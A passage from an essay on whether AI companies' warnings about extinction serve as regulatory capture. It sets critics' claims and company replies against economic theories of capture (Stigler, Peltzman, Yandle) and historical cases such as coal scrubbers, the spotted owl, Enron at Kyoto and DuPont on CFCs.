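His main example is from 2023, when European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination, deepfakes and the pollution of information. In March, Elon Musk and some other executives signed an open letter that warned of losing control of civilisation and called for a pause in training new language models. None of them paused, Kayser-Bril writes, so perhaps the letter had some other purpose. In May, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed another letter, about extinction. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its words that September and a few seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed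 in the United States. A few months later, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

On this account, the companies gained because present harms looked small beside the end of civilisation, and because they could claim that nobody else was able to control their machines. Kayser-Bril says Musk had used the method before, in 2013, when he promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that exists only in theory, to stop a high-speed railway in California.

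Kayser-Bril also says that the lists of AI risks in a 2016 American government document and a 2021 European Commission document do not mention societal collapse. Both documents came after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014 and Altman posted his warning in 2015. If Kayser-Bril is right about the documents, the early warnings had not yet changed what officials worried about. He focuses on when politicians started to listen, which was also when the companies had the most to gain from being heard.

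Sarah Shoker, the former OpenAI team leader, makes a narrower claim in the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. She says that talking about potential threats is more comfortable for Silicon Valley than talking about polarising issues such as data centres, surveillance and AI in warfare. A company may have to answer to a town for its effect on the water supply, but nobody can sue it over a catastrophe that has not happened. Shoker does not allege that anyone planned this benefit.

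Sacks makes a version of this argument about lawsuits. In the post of 13 September that Bolt reprints, he told Amodei and Altman that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. He accused them of wanting an approval process to replace that liability. A company whose model had passed an official test could then tell a court that the government had found it safe. The Townhall columnist adds that liability, unlike the cost of an audit, grows with the damage a product does, and complains that Amodei's essay does not mention liability.

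Daniel Kokotajlo accuses the companies of diverting attention from extinction itself. He left OpenAI in 2024 because he feared that AI was advancing faster than companies could control it, and he now leads an AI safety advocacy group. He told the Associated Press that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect this political will that has built up". If he is right, the companies respond to a frightened public's demands for action by loudly agreeing that the danger is grave, and they end up with inspectors they choose themselves. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, noted in the same report that the companies were not asking for more oversight from that centre.

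### Making the product sound powerful

Cal Newport, a computer scientist, calls the third practice "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford publishing a slick report, with an animated graphic, on its fear that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames. In this scenario, Ford says that this would be bad but that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport thinks Anthropic did much the same in June 2026 with *When AI builds itself*, a report on the possibility of AI systems improving themselves beyond human control.

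A warning that a program can redesign itself makes the program sound impressive, while Ford would only hurt its sales by warning that its trucks catch fire. When an AI company describes the danger, investors and customers hear a description of what the product can do, and the company raises more money than it would with modest claims. Bristow and colleagues had listed this benefit two years earlier, along with easier recruitment, since work on a technology that could end the world sounds important. Earlier critics used the word "criti-hype" for warnings that they thought served as advertising.

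Newport does not claim to know whether the executives are sincere. If they believe their products could destroy the economy or the species, he writes, the only moral response is to stop at once and try to stop everyone else. If they don't believe it, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich a small number of large stockholders. The early origin of the warnings makes insincerity less likely, but on Newport's view sincere executives are still guilty of not stopping, and someone who has feared extinction since 2015 has had more than ten years to do so. Like Sacks's remark on CBS, his argument rests on the weak premise that a believer would stop.

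The hosts of the *All-In* podcast, including Sacks, said in 2025 that Anthropic's warnings coincided with key moments in its fundraising. A hostile commentary, *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode of the All-In Podcast* (2025), notes that the same hosts agreed several times that AI poses an existential risk.

Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook told the Associated Press that the large companies could hold back smaller ones by presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors and for suppliers of computing power such as Nvidia and Google, an approach he called "genius". Small rivals would then find it harder to get money and chips, even if Congress passed no law.

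### Critics who disagree with one another

These people want different policies. Sacks opposes any approval process and would rely on customers and the courts to discipline companies. Asianet Newsable quotes him as saying, "If you can't control it, then don't do it." Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points out that Europe has already chosen the liability Sacks recommends. From 9 December 2026, he writes, Europe will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person need not prove the maker was careless. LeCun thinks openness is the best route to safety. Kayser-Bril regrets the weakening of the AI Act. Newport wants AI companies to behave like ordinary sellers, who explain what a product is good for and promise not to wreck the world with it.

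Others think Anthropic asks for too little. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, complains that the company favours the weaker of the available safety bills. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and takes the danger seriously, attacked a leaked draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he objects that the company seemed content to open negotiations with a compromise he would now find unacceptable.

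Their accounts of the facts also conflict, most plainly on data centres. Shoker thinks talk of extinction distracts the public from them. Gavin Baker, an investor who appeared on *All-In*, thinks Amodei has helped turn the public against AI, which increases opposition to building data centres. If Baker is right, the warnings are making one of the industry's present problems worse.

Sacks expects governments to adopt strict rules after a warning, while Kayser-Bril describes weak ones. Both could be right if the strict rules fell on small rivals and the weak ones covered discrimination and privacy, and Bristow and colleagues list both as gains for the companies. But a critic who relies on both arguments has to say which laws he means, because otherwise a strict law and the absence of any law would equally confirm his suspicion.

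The warnings may also have hurt Anthropic's business, contrary to the claim that they help it. According to Goargula AI News (2026), which summarises a Financial Times analysis, LeCun and Sacks both argue that Anthropic's warnings helped to bring about an American ban on foreigners using its newest models. The ban was temporary, but no company would want one. Critics could answer that the strategy went wrong, which is possible, but their charge would then be about what Anthropic hoped to gain rather than any benefit it received.

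### What the companies say

Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed a California transparency law only because Congress was slow, though he preferred a single federal standard. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry, and compared them to the labels on food and medicine. He also said he wanted to avoid the restrictive regulation that nuclear power had ended up with, which on his account light rules now would prevent.

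Amodei answered Sacks's post a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that the California law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. In August 2026, Kahn reports, he went further and said that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors".

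These answers are about start-ups, and Meta's revenue is far above $500 million, so the exemption doesn't address LeCun's complaint. Amodei wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open models, and Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* agrees that it has not called for one. Amodei says a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, and that this has never been his goal. He does want mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

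Amodei told Baker that the public distrusts AI mainly because the companies have not yet delivered the benefits they promised, and that a cheerful marketing campaign would not help. Anthropic and OpenAI also point to what they have given up. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Associated Press in response that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of both companies cited their own pauses when they called again for stricter rules.

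### What each account predicts

If Sacks is right about start-ups, we would expect Anthropic to push for rules that cost small companies more than they cost Anthropic, and to resist small-company exemptions or accept them only under pressure. LeCun's version predicts that Anthropic will favour duties that nobody who gives a model away can perform, such as monitoring every user, even where another rule would make people just as safe. It does not predict resistance to small-company exemptions, because the rivals he has in mind are large. Both versions predict that lobbying over particular clauses will follow the warnings, so a company that warned the public and then asked legislators for nothing would fit neither well.

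If extinction warnings deflect attention from present harms, then as the warnings increase, newspapers and legislators should spend less time on surveillance, copyright or deepfakes than they otherwise would have. If attention to both rises together, the deflection is weak or absent, whatever the companies intended. Companies that deflect on purpose should also warn most when a lawsuit or a bill about a present harm is close, and should accept laws about future catastrophe more readily than laws about liability. Kokotajlo's version predicts that companies will endorse broad principles and oppose, delay or soften the bills that would bind them soon.

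If a company warns about AI to promote itself, it should talk mostly about dangers that make its AI seem powerful, such as self-improvement, and much less about those that make it seem badly made, such as leaked data or wrong answers. It should warn more often before funding rounds and product launches, and investors who hear the warnings should be willing to pay more. It should also stop warning when the warnings start to drive customers away. Promotion would not easily explain a company that kept warning while it lost sales, or after a government had restricted its product.

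## What capture theory says about moral causes

David Sacks and Yann LeCun both assume that a company can profit from a rule that other people want for moral reasons. Between 1971 and 1999, when the rules in dispute concerned oil, trucks and liquor, economists worked out how this could happen. Bruce Yandle, who did most to bring morality into the theory, assumed that the moral campaigners were sincere and had come to their cause without help from business.

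### Why an industry would want rules

Most economists used to think that governments regulate to correct market failures. George Stigler argued instead in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. People now treat his article as the classic text on regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase there.

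Stigler began with the state's power to coerce, which even the richest company lacks. An industry can ask the state to give it tax money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or fix prices. He expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. Cash is less attractive because new firms arrive to claim a share of it. American oil companies, for example, benefited from import limits that cost the public about $5 billion a year. By Stigler's figures, $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to them, but they would have had to share it with every new refinery.

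Voters put up with this because each of them loses so little. Five billion dollars spread over some 200 million Americans was about $25 each, and finding out how the quotas worked and which candidates opposed them would have taken most people time worth more than that. The oil companies had billions at stake, so they had good reason to find out. They could also give a political party the two things Stigler said it needs, votes and resources.

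Moral argument plays almost no part in this account. The respectable explanation for the quotas was that the country needed its own oil in case of war, which Stigler thought would cause "uproarious laughter at the Petroleum Club". But the fact that people gave this explanation at all suggests that it served some purpose.

Stigler's theory also gives only limited support to the view that regulation favours big firms over small ones. Small firms have votes and sympathetic legislators, so they do better in politics than in the market. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day and the largest only 3.8%. But Stigler thought regulation would often slow the growth of new firms, because a firm that doesn't exist yet has no votes. On his theory, Sacks should worry more about the start-ups that regulation would stop from opening five years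 from now than about today's start-ups, which can lobby.

### Why no group wins everything

In Stigler's model, one group wins a kind of auction for political favour and then taxes everybody else. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, asked what a politician would do if he wanted the largest possible majority, M:

M = n × f − (N − n) × h

Here N is the number of voters. The politician favours n of them, and f is the net probability that a favoured voter will support him. The other N − n voters pay for the favour, and h is the net probability that one of them will oppose him. A bigger favour raises f, but it also raises h because the other voters have to pay more.

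The politician therefore stops before the industry would like him to. To illustrate with numbers that are not Peltzman's, suppose he sets the profit margin on a product, and at a margin of t dollars the industry sells (100 − t) thousand units. The industry's profit peaks at $2.5 million, when the margin is $50. But the last step, from $49 to $50, adds only $1,000 in profit, and customers resent that dollar as much as any other. Suppose also that each extra dollar of margin loses him as many votes as $20,000 of industry profit wins him. He will stop at $40, because the step from $39 added $21,000 in profit and the next would add only $19,000. The industry then earns $2.4 million, which is still most of the $2.5 million it could have earned.

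Peltzman also showed that a regulator can gain by treating members of the same group differently. Some consumers may get a subsidised price, and some producers may have to pay even though most benefit. So a safety law could cost Anthropic money even if the industry shaped it. A law that makes Anthropic money could also protect the public.

### The preacher and the bootlegger

In 1976 Yandle went to work for the Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed regulations that federal agencies had proposed. He had expected businesses to hate costly rules, but their representatives were sometimes afraid that he would succeed in getting rid of those rules.

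Yandle explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support the same laws because they have no legal competition on the day the bars and stores are closed. Regulators are content too, since the law is easy to administer.

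In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle generalized the story, arguing that social regulation lasts when two different groups demand it, one on moral grounds and the other for profit. The Baptists give a politician a reason he can state in public, and the bootleggers help cover his political expenses out of the money they expect to make. Yandle thought neither moral argument nor campaign money was enough on its own. This also explains why the oil industry needed national defense as a respectable reason for import quotas, since voters who know nothing about quotas still care whether their country could defend itself.

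Baptists might well support a ban on drinking on Sundays, but bootleggers would not, because they only want to limit competition. Yandle therefore expected businesses to care most about the details of a rule. Once a Sunday closing law is in force, the Baptists also help the bootleggers by checking that liquor stores stay shut.

The Baptists in Yandle's story do not work for the bootleggers and may never have met one. Boudreaux and Meiners, in *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle* (2020), call the combination "often unintentional" and say that the Baptists "truly dislike the bootleggers" whom they end up helping. Scott Alexander's defense of the AI companies, applied to Sunday closing laws, would be that preachers condemned drink long before the county had an illegal still, so the cause cannot be a bootlegger's trick. Yandle could accept all of this. In his model, the bootlegger profits because a real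 congregation, which he did nothing to create, is already asking for the law. The model therefore assumes that the moral cause arose independently, so the early origin of the AI warnings is no objection to it.

We also can't use the model to judge whether the Baptists are right about drink, because a bootlegger can profit from a good law as easily as from a foolish one.

The AI case differs from Yandle's story in an important way, because his Baptists and bootleggers are different people, whereas Sam Altman and Dario Amodei took up the subject of AI risk before they founded companies. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license AI systems and could take the licence away. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle wrote that this appeal "may well be altruistic—who can know?", but that it also showed Altman to be a potential bootlegger. OpenAI would help to decide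 the standards for everyone else, and could profit from having come first in a sheltered market.

Yandle can leave Altman's sincerity open, because it has no bearing on whether a licence would protect OpenAI from competitors.

If lasting rules need both groups, a moral campaign with no business support should usually fail. The Cato Institute's *Does Freedom Need Bootleggers* quotes Yandle and his grandson and co-author, Adam Smith, comparing such a campaign to "a sailboat without a breeze." The history of the AI warnings fits this prediction quite well. For more than a decade, people with small budgets warned of extinction and got no law. European and American politicians took up the subject in 2023, when the heads of rich companies were giving the same warning. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a politician who had just tried it might have listened to the old warnings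 even if no company had repeated them.

### Ways to borrow a cause

Bootleggers can choose how closely to work with Baptists. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* describes their alliances as often implicit and sometimes explicit. In a 2014 book, Smith and Yandle named four strategies, which are covert, non-cooperative, cooperative and coordinated. Two summaries of the book, John Locke Foundation's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the growth of social regulation* (2015) and Sloboda's review of *Bootleggers and Baptists* (2017), define some of the strategies differently. The table matches the strategies to what a bootlegger might do about Sunday closing.

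| How the business uses the cause | In the Sunday story | Smith and Yandle's name |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel support | Each side lobbies for the law without speaking to the other | Non-cooperative, according to the John Locke Foundation |
| Funding | The bootlegger gives money to the church's campaign | Cooperative, according to the John Locke Foundation |
| Open alliance | They campaign together in a common cause | Cooperative, according to Sloboda |
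| Moral language | The bootlegger gives speeches about keeping Sunday holy | Covert |
| Political broker | The governor brings both sides into one coalition | Coordinated |

Sloboda uses "non-cooperative" to describe a split industry, in which the firms with a new technology join the moral campaigners against the firms with the old one. The table has no separate row for this meaning. LeCun's complaint is similar, since he thinks companies that sell closed models are using safety fears against those that give their models away.

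These methods leave different evidence. Donations appear in accounts, and newspapers report open alliances, but parallel support may leave no evidence. A critic who finds no payments from a company to a campaign group has therefore ruled out only donations.

Critics who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture most often have moral language in mind as the method. Yandle noticed it in the arguments over the 1997 Kyoto climate treaty, where he saw bootleggers turn up "in Baptist costumes". The phrase implies that they did not hold the moral views they expressed. That would be true of an executive who learned to talk about extinction in 2023 because it impressed senators, but probably not of a founder who was already worried in 2013, even if both gave the same speech. The early record does help the defenders on this point, because it makes insincerity less likely.

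Smith and Yandle's later definition is less strict about sincerity. In a passage quoted by Carolina Journal, they define Baptists by "an avowed higher moral purpose or desire to serve the public interest", which people can avow insincerely. Yandle and another co-author, Andrew Morriss, added a character called the televangelist, who is skilled at spreading a message of goodness that hides what a rule really does. The theory therefore allows for insincere moralists but does not require them.

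### What an independent movement is worth

If Baptists are useful to bootleggers, the bootleggers might profit from supporting them. Shogren (1990), in *The optimal subsidization of Baptists by bootleggers*, modeled this and found that the most profitable subsidy is greater than zero unless a certain set of conditions holds. The subsidy also provides a "moral smoke screen" that makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much of the campaigning is for profit. Shogren concluded that existing estimates of profit-seeking might well be too low.

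A simpler example, which is illustrative and not Shogren's, shows what a movement saves a company that pays for only part of a campaign. A company would gain $40 million from a rule. The chance that the rule passes is x / (x + 10), where x is the total amount, in millions, that anybody spends campaigning for it. The company gains by adding to the campaign until x reaches 10. The tenth million raises its expected gain by about $1.05 million, which is slightly more than it costs, while an eleventh would raise it by only $0.95 million. It does not matter to the company who spends the money:

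| Advocates spend | Company spends | Chance the rule passes | Company's expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 million | 50% | $10 million |
| $6 million | $4 million | 50% | $16 million |
| $10 million | $0 | 50% | $20 million |

The more the movement does on its own, the less a company has to do to profit from it. In the last row, the company does best and has no contact with the advocates. An investigator who searched its accounts and emails would find nothing improper, and would also be right to clear it of capture, since it did nothing to bring the rule about.

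Another reason a company might prefer donations to lobbying is that people trust churches more than distillers. If the public gives a company's arguments half the weight it gives the advocates' arguments, the company must spend $8 million on its own lobbyists to get the same effect as a $4 million gift to the advocates.

The example assumes that the advocates want the same rule as the company, but a movement that nobody controls may want something different. People who support the ban that Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders propose are not helping frontier companies. If the rule in the example would cost the company $40 million, every successful rally makes its position worse. An independent movement therefore costs the company little but could hurt it, so the company has a reason to steer the movement towards a milder rule, or to wait until legislators start writing clauses and lobby over those.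 Steering and lobbying, unlike free riding, are actions that somebody may be able to detect.

### Raising rivals' costs

A fixed fee, like the approval queue that Sacks objects to, can burden a company and still benefit it if it hurts rivals more. If every AI developer had to pay $2 million a year for a safety audit, the fee would be 4% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 million and 0.004% for one that takes in $50 billion.

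The large company also pays for an audit and has to earn the money back. Suppose the small company had been keeping prices down and must now charge 4% more. If customers have nowhere else to go, the large company can also raise its prices by 4%, which would bring in up to $2 billion a year, compared with the audit's cost of $2 million. In practice it would probably get far less, since other large companies would still be competing with it, but it would need only a tiny fraction of that amount to profit.

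An exemption for small firms reverses the result. If the law applies only above $500 million in revenue, the audit costs the $50 million company nothing and slightly handicaps the large one. A company that sincerely pushes for such an exemption, as Amodei says Anthropic did in California, gives up this way of hurting start-ups. The exemption does less for a competitor just above the threshold, which would pay about 0.4% of its revenue.

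Harm to competitors also does not show that a rule is bad. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman made this point about American drug approval and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010. Large firms can handle the paperwork more easily than small ones, and many smaller banks closed or were sold after the reforms. But people may still be better off with safer drugs and safer banks. Someone who shows that an AI law would burden start-ups still has to compare that burden with whatever danger the law prevents.

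### Influence without a bargain

In the theories so far, politicians receive votes or money for what they do. Regulators can also come to share an industry's outlook without being paid. James Kwak, a legal scholar, called this cultural capture in "Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis" (2014), which discusses American financial regulators before the crash of 2008. In his account, it can happen when regulators side with people they see as members of their own group, defer to people of higher status, or listen to people they know socially. Regulators who change their minds in this way may feel that they are still serving the public faithfully.

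AI regulators are likely to be exposed to this kind of influence. An official who wants to understand a frontier model will probably ask the people who built it, or their former colleagues. These people may be brilliant and sincerely frightened, which would make them more persuasive than a lobbyist with a list of demands. They may also be right. If an official comes to fear extinction after a year of conversations with Anthropic's staff, he may have absorbed the company's outlook or learned something. It would help to know whether he has spent as much time with people who have no connection to the company, and whether he still takes seriously the dangers its staff seldom mention.

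Sociologists use the term co-optation for the way organisations absorb their critics. Philip Selznick introduced the idea in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted farming in the American South. The agency gave established local farming interests a say in its decisions so that they would not oppose it. This worked, but those interests then shifted the agency's policies towards their own aims. Selznick distinguished such cases from those in which outsiders get a formal role but no real power.

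Selznick's study shows that a company may change to suit a safety researcher who joins it, although critics of AI companies usually assume that only the researcher will change. Either change could have happened when Holden Karnofsky, who had funded work on AI risk, went to Anthropic, and we cannot tell which from the appointment alone.

William Gamson proposed a way to tell whether a movement has gained anything by cooperating. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he examined 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945, and asked whether each group's opponents accepted it as a legitimate voice and whether the people it spoke for gained what it wanted. He used "co-optation" for cases where a group won acceptance without the gains. For the AI safety movement, acceptance might mean jobs, invitations and desks for outside evaluators, and gains might mean binding limits on dangerous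 models. Daniel Kokotajlo fears that companies will deflect the public's demand for action. In Gamson's terms, this is a fear of co-optation, and it will come true if the movement keeps being accepted without winning those limits.

### Coalitions everywhere

The most serious objection to Yandle's theory is that it can fit almost any law. He wrote in 1999 that once someone explains the theory, bootleggers and Baptists seem to turn up constantly: "They are everywhere." Smith and Yandle went further in their book, concluding, according to the Cato Institute, that everyone is a little of each. Richard McKenzie, a former colleague, recalls in the volume edited by Boudreaux and Meiners that people who heard the idea over coffee used to ask what was wrong with it, because it seemed "too neat and settled".

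Their suspicion was reasonable, because nearly every law makes money for someone and has supporters who think it is right. A ban on lead paint helps companies that make paint without lead. If having a moral campaigner and a firm that profits from the law on the same side were enough to show capture, the ban would count as capture, and so would most laws that protect children. The theory becomes even harder to refute if companies count as bootleggers when they support a rule and also when they oppose it, on the grounds that they are holding out for better terms.

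Stigler's theory has a similar weakness. The first criticism in one of ProMarket's essays for the fiftieth anniversary of his article is that he overclaims. His own statistical results were mixed. He showed that in the early 1930s states allowed heavier trucks where many farmers owned trucks and where railways had less to fear from them, as one would expect if interest groups were shaping the rules. But states with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, which Stigler attributed to public concern about road damage. He also tried to explain when states began to license barbers, dentists and other occupations, but admitted that his results were "not robust".

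Another essay, in ProMarket (2021), argues that the theory has particular trouble explaining why new regulation begins, because industries have opposed too many new rules for us to believe that they acquired them all. The Civil Aeronautics Board had been regulating airlines for more than thirty years when Stigler wrote about it, but the federal approval body that Sacks predicts AI companies will capture does not exist. He is therefore applying the theory to new regulation, where it has been least reliable.

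Yandle's theory is still useful despite this objection, because he also said what to look for. The signs include stricter requirements for new plants than for old ones, exemptions for existing businesses, and rules that require a particular technology when setting a target would be enough. An AI law that required approval for every new model but exempted those already on sale would fit. Yandle also expected businesses to prefer a federal statute to lawsuits, because judges are unpredictable and a national industry cannot build a cartel around their decisions. Sacks's complaint about liability follows the same reasoning. If any of these signs is absent, the suspicion of capture should weaken.

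Researchers can sometimes trace the coalition itself. *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots* uses mandatory disclosure reports to study local votes on legalising alcohol in Arkansas. Liquor stores in neighbouring counties, where alcohol was already legal, often joined churches in opposing legalisation. The stores provided most of the money. Because the reports record who paid, they are much better evidence of a coalition than the fact that both groups would welcome the same result.

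### What it would take to prove capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought that scholars were too quick to diagnose capture. They reserved the word for regulation that moves away from the public interest consistently or repeatedly. On their account, anyone who alleges capture must do three things: say what the public interest requires, in a form that others can dispute; show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted; and show that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

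Suppose a bill requires government inspectors to test every powerful AI model, but the final law lets companies choose their own testers. A critic could argue that testers who depend on a company for business will miss more dangers. That argument provides an account of the public interest, and the change in the text shows a shift away from it. The critic still needs evidence that companies caused the shift, such as amendments a company's lobbyists sent to the committee and signs that the committee acted on them. Without such evidence, the critic can't rule out that legislators made the change because the government couldn't hire enough inspectors. Company warnings about extinction while the committee was sitting would, by themselves, show very little about who changed the clause.

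Carpenter and Moss also distinguished strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where a rule still does good but less than it should. Sacks wants no approval process. To justify this by capture alone, he would have to show that strong capture is likely. If he could show only weak capture, giving the inspectors more money and independence would make more sense.

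The early origin of the warnings has little to do with the public interest or the shift in policy. It is relevant to intent, but less than it seems, because an executive can favour his own company for sincere reasons. If Altman believes that OpenAI is one of the "good guys" he wanted to speed up in 2015, he could sincerely ask for a clause that helps it and harms its competitors. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the result would be capture only if the clause also left the public worse off than a fairer one would have.

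## What happened when industries took up other moral causes

Carpenter and Moss's test is easier to apply to older laws, because we know more about who asked for which clause and what happened next. In the cases below, companies came to support a cause that others had started. Yandle used three of them (scrubbers, the spotted owl and the Kyoto protocol) to illustrate his theory in 1999, but other accounts only partly support him.

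### Scrubbers and dirty coal

Power plants that burn coal give off sulphur dioxide, which damages lungs and causes acid rain. In 1971 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited new plants to 1.2 pounds of it per million BTU of heat they produced. A plant could comply by installing a scrubber, costly equipment that removed about 70% of the gas. Average eastern coal gave off about 4 pounds per million BTU, which a scrubber would cut to about 1.2. A plant could also comply without a scrubber by buying western coal, much of which contained little sulphur.

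MIT's *Clean Coal/ Dirty Air/ Trading Filth (A)* (2011), a teaching case that relies largely on work by the legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, traces how scrubbers became compulsory. A chapter of the Navajo tribe was the first to ask for them, in a lawsuit over coal plants in the Southwest. It lost, but environmental groups came to favour the same remedy. In 1976 congressional staff put it into a bill to protect regions where the air was still clean. Eastern coal producers, who had been campaigning for weaker pollution limits, supported the most expensive limit on offer only after that.

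The clause they wanted required a new plant to remove a fixed percentage of its sulphur, however clean its coal was. If the percentage is 90, a plant in Ohio needs a scrubber even if it burns western coal, so it has little reason to pay to ship that coal in. It can burn local coal that gives off 10 pounds, scrub that down to 1 pound, and meet the limit.

Some environmentalists even used the coal producers' argument. A Sierra Club lawyer complained that cheap western coal was making eastern high-sulphur coal hard to sell. The utilities, which would have to pay for the scrubbers, were fighting another part of the bill, so no well-funded lobby examined the clause before it became law in 1977.

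Ackerman and Hassler's *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) calls the result a "Multibillion-Dollar Bail-Out for High-Sulfur Coal Producers" in its subtitle. The EPA's planning office had preferred to lower the limit to 0.55 pounds and let each plant decide how to meet it. The office estimated that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars less than full scrubbing and produce cleaner air.

But the agency did not adopt full scrubbing either. In *Comment on Beyond the New Deal* (1981), Lowell Smith of the EPA and Russell Randle, a former colleague, argued that the critics were attacking a proposal from 1978. The final rule of 1979 let plants with cleaner coal remove a smaller percentage of sulphur dioxide. Official studies projected that by 1995 the country would emit 14% less sulphur dioxide than under the 1971 rule, with reductions in every region. The Midwest's reduction was only 3%, and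 it depended on a new kind of scrubber being as cheap as engineers hoped. Smith had managed one of these studies, so he was defending his own work. Still, a federal court upheld the rule, and months of public argument seem to have removed the worst of what eastern coal producers had won.

An older rule may have done more harm. Since 1970 the strictest federal standards had applied only to new plants, because refitting old ones was expensive. Utilities therefore kept old plants running for decades longer than legislators had expected. NYU Law's *A Law's Tragic Flaw* reports that Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke estimate that emissions from those plants killed hundreds of thousands of people. Congress made the distinction between old and new plants before eastern coal producers joined the environmentalists.

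### The spotted owl

In the early 1990s, courts and agencies closed millions of acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to protect the northern spotted owl. Environmentalists welcomed the closures, and so did some timber companies with their own land. Yandle quotes a June 1992 Wall Street Journal report on one of them, Weyerhaeuser. The company had restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own, while the rules kept loggers out of more than five million federal acres and lumber prices soared. Its first-quarter earnings rose 81% from a year earlier, to $86.6 million.

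This shows that Weyerhaeuser profited from the restrictions, but not that it did much to bring them about. The most suspicious fact in Yandle's account is that the company employed biologists to look for owl habitat on land it did not own. He doesn't say what it did with their findings. Without more evidence, Carpenter and Moss would call the profit a windfall.

The rule's success is also hard to judge. Biologists have found that the owl kept declining, partly because a larger species, the barred owl, moved into its forests. The decline might have been faster if logging had continued.

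### Kyoto, corn and Enron

In December 1997, 38 developed countries agreed in Kyoto to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Scientists had been warning about these gases for years, and governments had signed a first climate treaty in 1992.

American corn growers had a tax subsidy of 5.4 cents a gallon for corn ethanol before they found a moral argument for it. When politicians from oil states attacked the subsidy in 1998, the growers used Earth Day to advertise ethanol as a remedy for global warming, and the subsidy survived. Yandle credits the appeal to climate fears for the subsidy's survival, but votes in the corn states could also explain it, and he offers no evidence to distinguish between the two explanations.

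Enron, a Texas energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, was more ambitious. According to Schreuder's *Enron and the Kyoto Protocol*, it had made millions from trading permits to emit sulphur dioxide, and began lobbying for a similar market in carbon dioxide once Bill Clinton became president. Enron expected to profit from trading the permits and from selling natural gas, since utilities that burned gas would need fewer permits than those that burned coal.

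Enron's lobbyist, John Palmisano, wrote a memo from Kyoto on 12 December describing what he had won. MasterResource (2015), a free-market blog hostile to the treaty, printed it in full. He counted emissions trading as a victory, and said another clause, which let countries claim credit for reductions they paid for elsewhere, was "exactly what I have been lobbying for". He wanted Enron to push next for a clean-energy fund to give natural gas preferential treatment. He wrote that the company now had excellent credentials with Greenpeace and other green groups, and that these should be "cultivated and capitalized on (monetized)". His last line was "This agreement will be good for Enron stock!!"

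This record plainly shows Enron using the climate cause for its own ends. In notes from 1998 on the same blog, a critic inside the company wrote that staff began learning the climate science only several years after it had started pursuing climate policies. But Palmisano's self-interest also led him to ask for something sensible. He argued, against the American delegation, that trading needed rules about who owned a reduction and who was liable if it proved false. Traders need such rules to trust what they buy, and a market without them would do little for the climate.

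He predicted that countries would ratify the treaty within three years. In the United States, other industry lobbies fought it, and more than 60 senators sponsored a resolution against any version that left out developing countries. Clinton never submitted the treaty for ratification, according to declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2015). Enron lost to companies that wanted the opposite, even though it had a moral cause, a friendly administration and well-chosen clauses.

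### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont, the largest CFC producer, asked politicians to wait two or three years for more research and warned of the economic cost of acting too soon. DuPont also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat.

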